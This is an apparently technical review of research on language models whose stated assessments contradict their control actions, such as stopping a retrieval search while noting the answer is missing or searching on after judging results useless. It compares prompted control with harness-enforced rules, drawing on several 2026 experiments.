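# When a language model states the right assessment but takes the wrong action: implicit and explicit control in prompted systems

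## What a control decision is and how a model can contradict itself

A system built around a language model can search a collection of documents, run a calculation, ask its user a question, refuse a request or end the task. Choosing which of these to do next is a control decision. Often the language model makes this decision in the same pass in which it assesses the situation, and its choice can contradict the assessment it writes. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) gives an example. A small IBM model was asked where Iowa State's football coach came from and was given some passages from a keyword search. It could stop there or fetch more passages. The model gave as its reason "Passages do not explicitly contain the answer", but it chose to stop. Further searching would have found the right passage (the answer is Massillon, Ohio). The same mismatch caused 28 of the model's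 44 failures on questions of this kind.

The choice between stopping and searching is a *control decision*, a choice about what the system does next, not what it writes. A *judgement-action gap* occurs when a model's judgement supports one action but the model takes another. Researchers also use the terms "knowing-doing gap", "know-act gap" and "belief-action gap". These terms are not quite interchangeable, because the researchers who use them establish what the model knows in different ways.

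### How a prompted system runs

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It keeps no memory from one call to the next. An ordinary program around the model, the *harness*, does everything else. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness assembles the prompt from instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools, then reads the model's output. A tool is any program, such as a calculator or a search engine, that the model can request by writing its name and inputs in an agreed format. If the output contains such a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Retrieval is the special case in which the tool looks up passages of text.

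*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that run the loop in its simplest form. The agents answer questions that need two separate facts. In each round, the model writes a short thought and then one of three actions: search for a paragraph, look up the next sentence that contains a given keyword, or finish with an answer. The harness carries out the action and appends the result. The model has a budget of eight actions.

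Nothing in this loop checks the model's progress unless a developer adds such a check. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle at the centre of Codex, the company's coding agent. One turn can include many model calls and tool calls, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user, which OpenAI treats as the signal to return control to the user. The message may contain an answer or a question. So the model stops, answers, asks or calls a tool by producing text in a certain form. In the models that Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, the decision to use a tool depends on whether the next token is the marker that opens a tool call.

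### One decision, made twice

Sun defines a *decision point* as a triple (A, c, δ). A is a finite set of actions. The context c is whatever bears on the choice: the conversation so far, retrieved evidence, the results of earlier checks, estimates of various kinds, hard limits such as a budget. The decision function δ maps the context to one action:

δ(c) = a, where a ∈ A.

The function can be a hand-written rule, something learned from data, or a calculation that picks the action with the highest utility. Sun requires the function to be explicit and to always produce the same action for the same context.

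For the football question, A contains two actions, "stop" and "expand". The context consists of the question, the passages collected so far and the number of searches left. There are at most two searches, which take the collection from three passages to six and then nine. Sun tested the same model on this decision in two set-ups.

In one of them, a single call gives the model the question and the passages and instructs it not to use its own knowledge. The model writes "stop" or "expand" along with a reason in free text. This is *implicit control*, where the model assesses the situation and picks the action in the same call, with no separate rule linking the two. A δ exists in some sense, since the model does produce an action, but it is spread through the model's weights and nobody can read it.

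The other set-up splits the decision into steps. The model answers only whether the passages explicitly contain the answer, and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose it replies "no" with confidence 0.9. Code converts the reply into a *signal*, an exposed quantity on which the decision depends. Here the signal is the estimated probability that the passages are sufficient, which is 0.1 (Sun also rescales it, which does not matter for the example). A *decision rule* then maps the signal to an action, in this case "stop" at 0.8 or above and "expand" below that. The harness executes the result by fetching more passages. This is *explicit control*, and it rules out the contradiction in the football example by construction, because the model never writes "stop". In the fused call, the model generates both the sentence about the missing answer and the word "stop", and only its own tendency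 towards consistency links them.

Stating the rule in the prompt is not a reliable substitute for explicit control, because the model still has to apply the rule and can fail to. Control becomes explicit when something outside the model call maps the assessment to an action. If the harness carries out the rule so that the model cannot choose otherwise, it is an *enforced rule*.

The separation should have two benefits. The first is repeatability, since the same signal always gives the same action. However, the signal in this example still comes from a language model, so the same passages could produce a somewhat different score another time. The second is that failures are easier to locate. Because the signal is recorded at every step, an engineer can check whether the score was wrong, whether the rule mapped a correct score to a bad action, or whether the right action was badly executed.

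An explicit rule does not guarantee a correct signal, and it will act on a wrong one. Sun's best version combined the model's confidence with a measure of how closely the passages resembled the question, and it still failed on three of the fifty questions where more searching would have found the right passage. In all three, both components were high when they should have been low. The passages were on topic but did not contain the answer, and the rule correctly stopped the search given those numbers. On a harder set of questions, 40 of 41 failures occurred because the search engine never retrieved the right passage within the budget, so a better estimate of sufficiency would not have helped. In such cases, the log shows which part to fix.

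### Finding out what a model judges

We can say that a model contradicted itself only if we know what its assessment was, which is harder to determine than it looks. Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to determine it.

A *stated judgement* is an assessment that the model writes in its output or reasoning during the task, like the remark about the passages. Anyone can compare it with the action and see whether the two disagree. But models often state no judgement, or state it in prose that a program can badly misinterpret. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the move each one announced with the move it made. A program that searched the reasoning of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, for phrases like "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of the decisions it could read. The models had mentioned several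 possible moves before settling on one, and the program kept picking up the wrong one. When Wang took the announced move from a labelled line instead, the figure fell to 0.7%. Wang also distinguishes between the step from an assessment to an announced move and the step from the announced move to the actual one. A model can almost always make the move it announces and still announce one that doesn't fit its assessment.

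A deeper worry is that written reasoning may not produce the action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool, using only its internal state. When they altered that state and the decision flipped, the model's written reasoning often supported the new choice. So a stated reason can justify a choice already made. This worry has less force in the cases at issue here, because "the answer is not in these passages" is hardly a rationalisation of the decision to stop looking.

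When a model states no assessment, researchers can ask for one. A *side-channel judgement* is the model's answer to a question asked on a separate copy of the conversation, which leaves the original run undisturbed. Zhang and colleagues asked such a question after every search result, allowing only the answers "useful" and "useless", and so got a judgement at every step. But the answer comes from a different prompt. It shows that the model can make the assessment when asked, but doesn't show whether it made one during the task. Cheng and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on asking, because a direct question about a model's own limits turns its attention to self-assessment, whereas in ordinary use the prompt is about the problem.

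How much this matters seems to vary, but it can be checked. For the open models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, side-channel answers agreed with the judgements the models had stated in their own reasoning at 87–96% of decision points, and the main result held with either kind. That is fairly reassuring for this task. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives less evidence of the same type. Its model moved through a small maze drawn in text, and in three cases it walked into a wall although it reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, and they are too few to establish a rate.

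A *decoded judgement* is read from a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, so the model doesn't have to state it. Researchers read it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from the activations. They collect activations from many labelled examples, fit a set of weights that separates the labels, and test the probe on examples it has not seen. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which a probe could tell true factual statements from false ones using activations in the early to middle layers.

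In *steering*, researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs and see whether the output changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations that preceded tool calls, subtracted the average for cases without a tool call, and added a multiple of the difference. In the most responsive set-up, this changed 79% of the decisions not to call a tool into tool calls.

Steering matters for the argument because a probe, by itself, shows only that some information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests this difference with a probe for truth. It splits a model's activations into thousands of components, removes selected sets of them, and measures how often the model's true-or-false answers flip. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped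 13–27% of the answers. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only components shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did. This is one model on one task, but it shows that a probe can rely heavily on components that have little to do with what the model does.

The labels used to train a probe create another problem. Cheng and colleagues trained their probe to separate the questions a model gets right ten times out of ten without tools from all the others, and they treat its output as the model's own belief about whether it needs a tool. But a probe can learn any feature that correlates with its labels. Theirs worked better on arithmetic than on factual questions, and they suggest that this is because difficult sums look difficult. A probe that had learned to detect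 the length of a sum would do well on such a test, even if the model had formed no belief about whether it needed a calculator. A perfect probe would also match the true label on every question, so every wrong decision about a tool would count as the model acting against its own belief, regardless of what the model had done with the information.

A decoded judgement is weaker evidence of self-contradiction than a stated one. A stated judgement and the action that contradicts it are both the model's own output from the same run, whereas a decoded judgement is the output of a classifier that other people trained on labels they chose. To claim that the model "knew", we have to infer that it reached a particular conclusion from the fact that a classifier can decode it. Steering can support that inference if changing the decoded quantity changes the action, but a failed attempt is less conclusive.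 Okcu and colleagues added a vector associated with a particular move at a site from which they could predict how settled the model's choice was. The model made the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of equal size. They point out that the model might still use the information through a route their edits did not affect.

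## Stopping a search although the answer is missing

The question about Iowa State's football coach comes from an experiment in which Sun recorded, in one output, what a model wrote about its evidence and what it did next. The experiment is small and some of its published figures are inconsistent, but it is simple enough that we can work out how much of the failure comes from the model acting against its own judgement.

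### The experiment

Sun took 2,000 items from Natural Questions, a public dataset that pairs questions people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages that answer them. The collection consists of the 2,000 answer paragraphs, one per item, which the search engine ranks with BM25, a standard formula that scores a paragraph by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

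The test uses 150 of the questions, divided into easy, medium and hard groups of fifty by the rank of the paragraph that belongs to each question. For an easy question, the paragraph ranks in the top three, so the system has it from the start. For a medium question, it ranks fourth to ninth, so one or two more rounds of retrieval will bring it in. For a hard question, it ranks below ninth, so the system cannot retrieve it within its budget.

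A run succeeds if the collected passages contain the text of the correct answer when the system stops. The model never has to answer the question. Every run on an easy question succeeds, whatever the system does, and a system that always fetched all nine passages would also succeed on every medium question. Success rates therefore don't penalise unnecessary searching, and only the number of extra rounds shows it. A run on a hard question can also succeed, because a short answer may appear by chance in a paragraph about something else.

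The implicit version is the fused call from the football example, run with IBM's Granite 4 Micro. The three explicit versions receive the same passages and all use the rule with the 0.8 threshold. They differ only in where the signal comes from.

One version takes it from the Granite model's separate judgement of the passages, as described earlier. Another makes no language model call. A small embedding model turns the question and each passage into a vector, and the signal is the highest cosine similarity between the question and any passage, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, which is not the same as containing the answer. The last version mixes the two:

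signal = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × judge's estimate

With these weights, neither component can end the search alone. A similarity of 1 contributes only 0.4, so the judge's estimate must be at least about 0.67 for the sum to reach 0.8. If the judge's estimate is 1, the similarity must still be at least 0.5.

Sun's table gives these success rates, with the average number of extra retrieval rounds in brackets:

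| Questions | Fused call | Model judge | Similarity | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% (0.10) | 100% (0.62) | 100% (1.12) | 100% (0.84) |
| Medium | 14% (0.08) | 88% (1.34) | 90% (1.66) | 94% (1.62) |
| Hard | 14% (0.14) | 18% (1.66) | 18% (1.84) | 18% (1.84) |

The fused call hardly ever searched again. Its averages come to 16 extra rounds over all 150 questions, out of a possible 300, and it searched slightly less on medium questions than on easy ones. A program that always printed "stop" would have behaved almost identically. The 14% on medium questions is partly luck. The four extra rounds on those questions could have helped at most four of them, so for at least two of the successes, the first three passages must have happened to include the answer text.

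The model judge responds to whether the answer is there. It led to 31 extra rounds on the easy questions, 67 on the medium ones and 83 on the hard ones. Always fetching everything would take 100 in each group. Similarity separates the groups less well (56, 83 and 92), as expected of a signal that tracks the subject of a passage. Its success rate on medium questions is slightly higher than the judge's, largely because it leads to more searching, which the success measure rewards.

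The gap between implicit and explicit control does not depend on a lucky choice of settings. Sun replayed the saved signals of the mixed version under other settings, and success on medium questions stayed far above that of the fused call each time. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 cut success on medium questions to 78% and saved some rounds on easy questions (0.66 on average). Raising it to 0.9 gave 92% but took 1.16 rounds. Changing the weight on similarity, with the threshold back at 0.8, gave between 78% and 90%. Sun had also fixed the original settings beforehand on thirty separate questions.

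Sun's published figures don't all agree. The text gives medium success as 12% for the fused call and 86% for the model judge, but the table has 14% and 88%. The failure analysis lists 44 failures for the fused call, which matches the text. Each difference is one question and changes nothing important. The discrepancy for the mixed version is more of a problem. The main table gives it 94% on medium questions, which matches the count of three remaining failures, but the threshold sweep gives 88% for the same setting and questions. Chance variation between model runs can't explain the difference, because the sweep only replays saved signals. If 88% is right, mixing the signals brought no gain over the judge alone, and Sun's claim that the mix performs best on medium questions is wrong. The claim that an explicit rule beats the fused call holds either way.

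Both signals were high in the mixed version's three medium failures, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weights make it nearly impossible for the system to stop when only one signal is high. Still, Sun seems right that reweighting the two signals is unlikely to help. Sun suggests signals of a different type, such as requiring the judge to quote the exact words that contain the answer, or checking whether the passage contains an entity of the expected kind, like a date or a place. For the hard questions, Sun proposes either a better search engine or a signal that further searching has stopped helping.

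### What the model wrote when it stopped

Sun logged the model's reasons for its choices and sorted those from its 44 failures on medium questions. In 28 of these failures (64%), the mismatch was the same as in the football example. In another of these 28 runs, the question was what it means to fuse the spine. The model wrote "Passages do not explicitly contain the meaning" and stopped. The model was right that the answers were missing in these runs, since a run fails only if the passages don't contain the answer text.

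In 13 other failures, the model relied on a wrong passage. Asked which two teams played in the 2018 Super Bowl, it found a passage that listed the Steelers and the Patriots and stopped searching, although the expected answer was the Philadelphia Eagles. Asked where *Walking Tall* was filmed, it accepted Astoria, Oregon, when the answer was Squamish, British Columbia. In these cases the model acts in line with its judgement, but the judgement is wrong. Sun classifies the last three failures as "other". The only printed example looks like a similar mistake, in which the model found a passage that credited the Patriots with nine Super Bowl appearances when the expected answer was ten.

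Sun describes the core failure as "the assessment is correct, but the action is wrong". That fits most of the failures, but it can't account for the whole difference between the two versions. If Sun had kept the fused call and all its assessments, and had only added code to retrieve again after each "the answer is not here", this would at best have turned all 28 contradictory runs into successes. (Some would have needed two rounds, and so a second correct assessment.) With the six runs that succeeded anyway, that makes 34 of 50, or 68%. The explicit version with the model judge succeeded on 43 or 44, depending on which of Sun's figures one uses.

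So binding the action to the assessment can explain at most 28 of the 37 additional successes, or about three quarters. At least nine need another explanation, and part of the gain must come from better assessment. The most likely source is the group of 13, where the fused call mistook a wrong passage for the right one. A call that only has to say whether the passages explicitly contain the answer may make that mistake less often. The threshold probably helps as well. If the judge says "yes" with a confidence of 0.7, the system searches again, so a hesitant mistake does not end the search. Sun did not test these explanations separately.

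### Whether this was a contradiction

Whether the 28 cases show a model acting against its own judgement depends on details of the set-up, most importantly the order of the output. If the output began with "stop", the remark about the missing answer came after the decision and couldn't have influenced it. Acting before writing any assessment is a different fault from disregarding one. Sun doesn't report the order. The prompts in the paper's other two experiments ask for the action first, followed by a question or attribute where one is required, which suggests a similar format here but doesn't prove it. Order can matter. In a survey experiment on housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for the explanation before the choice changed the choices of three models to different degrees.

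The word "stop" is also ambiguous. Sun intends it to mean that the passages suffice, but a model could just as easily take it to mean "give up", especially as the instructions forbid it to use its own knowledge. On that reading, the absence of the answer from the passages is a good reason to stop. This also fits the near-constant behaviour of the fused call, since the model would write "stop" whether or not the answer was there. Stopping with two rounds of searching left would still be a bad decision, but the model would be misunderstanding the options, not contradicting its own assessment.

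Larger agents do give up like this. *SciExplore* (2026), a test of agents on scientific research tasks, describes one that had to find mutations in a particular gene associated with protein deposits in the brain. The agent ran a sensible keyword search, found no direct match on the first page of results, concluded that no such evidence existed and ended the task. Some designers separate the two meanings of "stop". The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) has one way to end when the evidence supports an answer and another when it finds that the question can't be answered within its limits. Sun's experiment could easily have tested the ambiguity by replacing "stop" with two actions, "the passages suffice" and "give up".

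Sun did not test a version in which the model writes its assessment first and then picks the action in the same call. If that fixed most of the 28 cases, the output format would be the cause, and a developer could fix the problem without a separate rule. The prompt in this experiment also lacked an explicit instruction to retrieve more when the answer is missing, although Sun tried stating the decision logic in the prompt in another experiment.

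It would also help to know whether the model wrote "the passages do not explicitly contain the answer" on the easy questions too. If it did, the sentence would be closer to a habit than to an assessment. The separate judge's results show that the same model can tell the cases apart to some degree when that is its only task, but they don't show that it did so in the fused call.

Sun shows that one small model often produces a correct assessment and an unsuitable action in the same output, and that splitting the call and adding a rule removes most of the damage. The reason for the mismatch is unresolved. An engineer who only wants a working retrieval system may not care much about the reason, because the explicit version helps under any of these explanations. The reason matters to anyone who wants to predict whether a larger model with a better prompt would still need the rule. Sun concedes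 that some of the gaps may narrow as models improve, and ran this experiment only on Granite.

### Checks that a search agent must pass before it stops

Stopping too early also happens in systems other than small models with a plain prompt. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) introduced SeekBench, which examines search agents step by step across 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions. According to *DoGBench* (2026), SeekBench found that agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of the evaluated runs. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent had itself judged the evidence insufficient, so some of these runs may resemble Sun's Super Bowl question more than the football one.

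Asking a model whether retrieved text is sufficient predates Sun's experiment. *Sufficient Context* (2024) gave a model a question and some documents and had it label the documents sufficient or insufficient for inferring the answer. The purpose was to decide when a system should decline to answer and to diagnose invented answers. Several systems from 2026 instead put such a check inside the search loop, where it can override the agent's decision to stop.

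*Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is closest to Sun's design. Its search agent can choose "end", but the harness treats this only as a proposal. A second model, the auditor, tries to write an answer from the evidence that the agent has kept. It then checks whether anything is missing, whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the pieces fit together. If the auditor returns "search_more", it also identifies the gap, and the harness only lets the agent change the direction of the search next, so the agent can't immediately choose "end" again. The auditor is a language model and can be wrong, but the harness enforces the link between its verdict and the agent's next action. On four benchmarks, the full system found considerably more of the relevant documents than comparable systems. It also manages memory and search direction differently, so those scores don't show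 how much the audit contributes.

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) isolates the stopping decision better by leaving the search agent unchanged and adding a check that breaks the question into the facts it requires. To find out where a film's director was born, for instance, an agent needs one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. A small model trained for this purpose compares each required fact with each retrieved sentence and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The search may stop only when every required fact has a match. This rule prevents the error that made Sun's mixed signal fail, which was to treat one strong passage on the right subject as enough.

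Roh and Han tested an agent built on a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, most of which require two facts. On 511 of these questions, the agent stopped although at least one required fact had no match. Roh and Han then forced it to continue on those questions until every fact had a match or it had used its eight rounds. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. It rose by 26.2 percentage points on questions where the search found the missing facts and by 2.7 points on the others.

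Roh and Han tested how much of this improvement comes from the signal and how much from searching longer, which Sun's success measure can't separate. Forcing the agent through all eight rounds on the same questions gave 31.1%. So once the check has picked out the questions that need more work, the agent can get nearly all of the improvement without knowing when to stop. At that point, the signal mainly reduces the number of rounds, and perhaps improves the answer slightly because less irrelevant text piles up.

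Roh and Han also compared their check with something close to Sun's model judge. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model read the evidence and answered whether it was sufficient, and the search stopped once the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.95. On HotpotQA, this judge ended the search on 43% of questions, often too soon. The resulting answers scored a modest 1.9 points lower on word overlap with the correct answers than those under the fact-by-fact check, and on exact matches Roh and Han claim only that their check is no worse. So asking a model directly whether the evidence is sufficient gives a usable signal, despite the early stops.

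A weakness of the check is that it needs a list of the required facts. Roh and Han used either the dataset's annotations or a list that a model generated from the question alone. The generated lists matched the annotated ones poorly on HotpotQA, yet making the agent keep searching still raised its accuracy over all 1,000 questions by 7.1 points, compared with 8.2 for the annotated lists. A bad list tends to make the check block stopping, which prolongs the search but doesn't produce an unsupported answer. The main tests also used a small pool of passages that always contained the evidence. When Roh and Han let a 3-billion-parameter agent search all of Wikipedia, the share of questions on which the check ever allowed a stop fell from 67.6% to 6.4%. They didn't test large models or ask the agent for its own judgement, so their result concerns stopping too early in general and doesn't show whether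 the agent knew that evidence was missing.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) uses ordinary code instead of a language model to check whether a task is complete. An agent that wants to declare a task complete must submit a certificate. For each required part of the answer, the certificate gives the value, the tool results that support it and the operation that produced it, such as a sum or a ranking. The code checks that no part is missing and that each cited result exists, succeeded and concerns the right entity and dates. It then repeats the operation and compares the values. If any check fails, the verdict is "continue", with a reason code. A separate outcome, "stuck", depends on whether any way of recovering is left. Because a failed check is not treated as proof that the task is complete or that it is hopeless, the ambiguity of Sun's "stop" does not arise.

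Liu started agents from 66 situations in which the evidence was still incomplete. With the certificate check, none declared completion without support. With a controller modelled on the stopping logic of an existing agent program, 40 did. When a language model judged from the full record whether the agent was done, 18 did. The language model also wrongly judged 21 of 66 finished agents to be unfinished, an error the certificate check never made.

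The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the check is designed to block most of the faults that Liu introduced. The number of tasks completed properly is more informative. In 132 runs each, half of which began with complete evidence, agents finished 97 with a supported answer under the certificate check and 92 under the controller. Neither system held back a run that began complete, so the totals imply 31 and 26 proper completions among the 66 runs that began incomplete. The check replaced 40 unsupported endings with five more supported answers and many runs that ended without a declared answer. That is preferable for many purposes, but preventing an agent from stopping early doesn't ensure that it finds the missing evidence.

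The certificate check added about 0.9 decision turns and 4,650 tokens per run. Someone must also specify in advance which parts an answer must have and which operations are allowed. This is easy for Liu's synthetic lookups and calculations, but it is hard to see what the specification would be for an open question like the one about fusing the spine. The guarantee also covers only the record, so a false value returned by a tool would pass.

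*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for agents that search for dozens of rounds. The controller receives the share of newly retrieved documents that are new to the agent, the similarity of successive queries, the similarity of the current query to the original question and, on some tasks, how many of the question's criteria the evidence covers. A prompted language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses these numbers to choose "continue", "intervene" or "stop". The prompt describes when each action is appropriate but deliberately contains no thresholds. By the definitions used here, this control is only half explicit, because an engineer can read the signals but cannot predict the action from them.

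The controller is mainly meant to correct the opposite fault, which Zhang and colleagues measured, in which agents keep searching to no purpose. But it also lengthened the searches of an agent that tended to stop too soon. On a benchmark of difficult research questions, that agent's average number of searches rose from 14.4 to 18.2, and the share of relevant documents it found rose from 18.6% to 30.5%. Its accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 12.0%.

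Soudani and colleagues describe a failure that can occur when the signal measures something other than sufficiency. An agent had to name a short film. By the thirteenth round it had found the director and a document that described the film, and it ran one more query to check that the director had made no other film on the same theme. The query returned nothing new, and the controller chose "stop". The agent had not yet written down the title, and its final answer omitted it. Without the controller, the same agent searched for 37 rounds and answered correctly.

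## Searching on after judging the source useless

Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep searching after the search has stopped helping. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer a two-step question with a search tool that no longer worked. The model called every result irrelevant. At its sixth step it recalled that Barlow was in a band, but it kept searching until its budget ran out and never gave an answer. In another run on the same question, the harness made the model answer after five useless results, and its answer was correct.

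Earlier work had shown that search agents search too much, but not whether they detect it. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times per question. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while further searches kept using more computation. Soudani and colleagues found the same pattern on unmodified research tasks. Most of their agents came close to their final accuracy within a few rounds but kept searching, and the controller saved an average of 14 searches per question on one benchmark without lowering average accuracy. Whether an agent stops too early or searches too long seems to depend on the model. The check that exposed early stops in Roh and Han's 7-billion-parameter agent mainly saved unnecessary searches in a smaller one.

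### A search tool that fails on schedule

Zhang and colleagues needed to know at every step whether a result was useful and whether the source would recover. They used HotpotQA questions, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contain the required facts. To make the source fail, they replaced a search result with a paragraph from another question's collection. They ran every question under six schedules:

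- the source never fails;
- it fails throughout;
- it fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers (three schedules);
- it works for two results and fails from the third one on.

An agent that leaves after the first useless result loses the questions on which the source would have recovered, but one that never leaves wastes its eight actions whenever the source fails throughout. Success is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six schedules, with unanswered questions counted as wrong.

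Four of the seven agents use the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). Two use Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5. The seventh uses Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained with reinforcement learning to search.

In the side channel, every model whose judgements Zhang and colleagues recorded called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most models also recognised useful results, so they weren't just answering "useless" by habit. When they first saw a paragraph that contained a required fact, three of the open models and Haiku called it useful 77–98% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time, and Search-R1 called nearly everything useless.

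The agents' actions did not match these judgements. With a source that failed throughout, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of the questions where they had judged five results in a row useless. Llama-3.1-8B answered on 1 of 282 such questions, Qwen3-8B on 1 of 292, Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. Qwen2.5-7B answered on 3 of 122, and had fewer such questions because it often answered after the first useless result. When the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless judgements, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions. The three smallest models knew less but would also have gained by stopping, since they were right on 15–17% of questions when forced to answer at that point and on at most 7% when they continued.

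### Telling evidence from the clock

An agent that acts on its judgements should become more likely to stop as useless results accumulate. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test that compares how often the agent answers after four or five failed results with how often it answers after one or two. But if the source fails from the start, the number of failures is also the number of steps taken, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever it had seen, scored +0.5.

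So they compared different histories at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results. In history A, it judged all five useless. In history B, it judged the second one useful and the other four useless, so its current run of useless results is only three long. Four invented agents would behave as follows:

| Invented agent | After history A | After history B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
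| Answers after five useless results in a row | answers | searches | +1 |
| Always answers after the fifth result | answers | answers | 0 |
| Answers only with its last action | searches | searches | 0 |
| Answers after the fifth result only if an earlier one was useful | searches | answers | −1 |

The *time-matched contrast*, written Δ, is this difference in probabilities:

Δ = P(answer | all results so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

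Zhang and colleagues compute the score separately after three, four, five and six results and take a weighted average. They leave out the final action because every agent has a reason to answer then. In their simulations, an agent that follows the five-in-a-row rule perfectly scored +0.38 rather than 1, because after three or four results it keeps searching under either history.

Success rates can't replace this measure. On a source that fails throughout, the first three invented agents all end up answering from memory. If their memories are equally good, they have the same success rate, although only the first responds to the evidence. The agents differ in how many searches they make and in how they behave when the budget changes. With sixteen actions, the agent that waits for its last action searches twice as many times before giving the same answer.

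Without any help, the four open models had contrasts between −0.02 and −0.11. A negative value can be reasonable, since an agent that has found one useful fact has more to answer with. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a second statistical model that separates the effect of the current run of useless results from that of an earlier useful result. Each further judgement that a result was useless made the three smallest models 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to stop searching and answer.

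### What the prompt can change

Perhaps the agents simply lacked information. Zhang and colleagues added one piece at a time:

- *Permission*: the agent may answer from its own knowledge.
- *Budget*: permission, plus the limit of eight actions, a countdown and a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong.
- *Stated rule*: permission, plus an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row.
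- *Call cost*: the budget text, plus a price of 0.05 points per search or lookup, where a correct answer earns 1 point.
- *Running count*: the agent sees its own judgement and the current number of consecutive useless results, and has to weigh continuing against answering now.

The table gives the success rate over the six schedules, with the time-matched contrast in brackets. The last two rows show a rule that the harness applies.

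| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Permission | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Stated rule | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
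| Call cost | 32.6% (−0.18) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
| Running count | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | not run |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

Permission did little to help the two weakest models. It made Qwen3-8B answer earlier, but indiscriminately. On 55% of questions where the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real results.

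The budget text raised success for every model, in some cases by more than the enforced rule did. But on a failing source, the three smallest models gave 51–79% of their answers with the last action allowed. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the median answer came at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. The number of searches roughly doubled, but success did not improve. Qwen3-32B depended less on the deadline, answering around the sixth action, or the seventh with the doubled budget. However, it answered as readily after history B as after history A.

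The stated rule is the most direct test of whether a prompt can replace code, and the models followed it only partly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B moved slightly in the right direction, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08, compared with +0.37 and +0.33 when the harness applied the same rule. The other two models answered early regardless of their judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Zhang and colleagues tested on 200 questions, also followed the rule only partly. It answered 56.5% of the questions on a source that failed throughout. Its overall success rate was 56.1%, between 51.8% unaided and 61.1% under the enforced rule.

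To follow the stated rule, a model has to judge each result, keep count across several calls and apply the threshold. With a running count in the prompt, the model no longer has to keep count itself, but the three models that received one still did not stop based on it. However, that prompt never mentioned the threshold of five. The rule and the count each failed alone, and no condition combined them, though an engineer would probably try that next. Whether the combination would work is therefore unknown.

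Adding the call cost to the prompt had no effect beyond that of the budget text for the three smallest models, which still answered at the deadline. With the call cost in the prompt, Haiku answered 98.5% of the questions on a failing source, and its overall success rose to 66.3%, about five points above the enforced rule. Part of that lead may come from better handling of badly formatted replies in the later runs. Stating the scoring is still worthwhile for anyone who wants only correct answers from Haiku, although its answers depended on the evidence no more than before.

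### Whether searching on was reasonable

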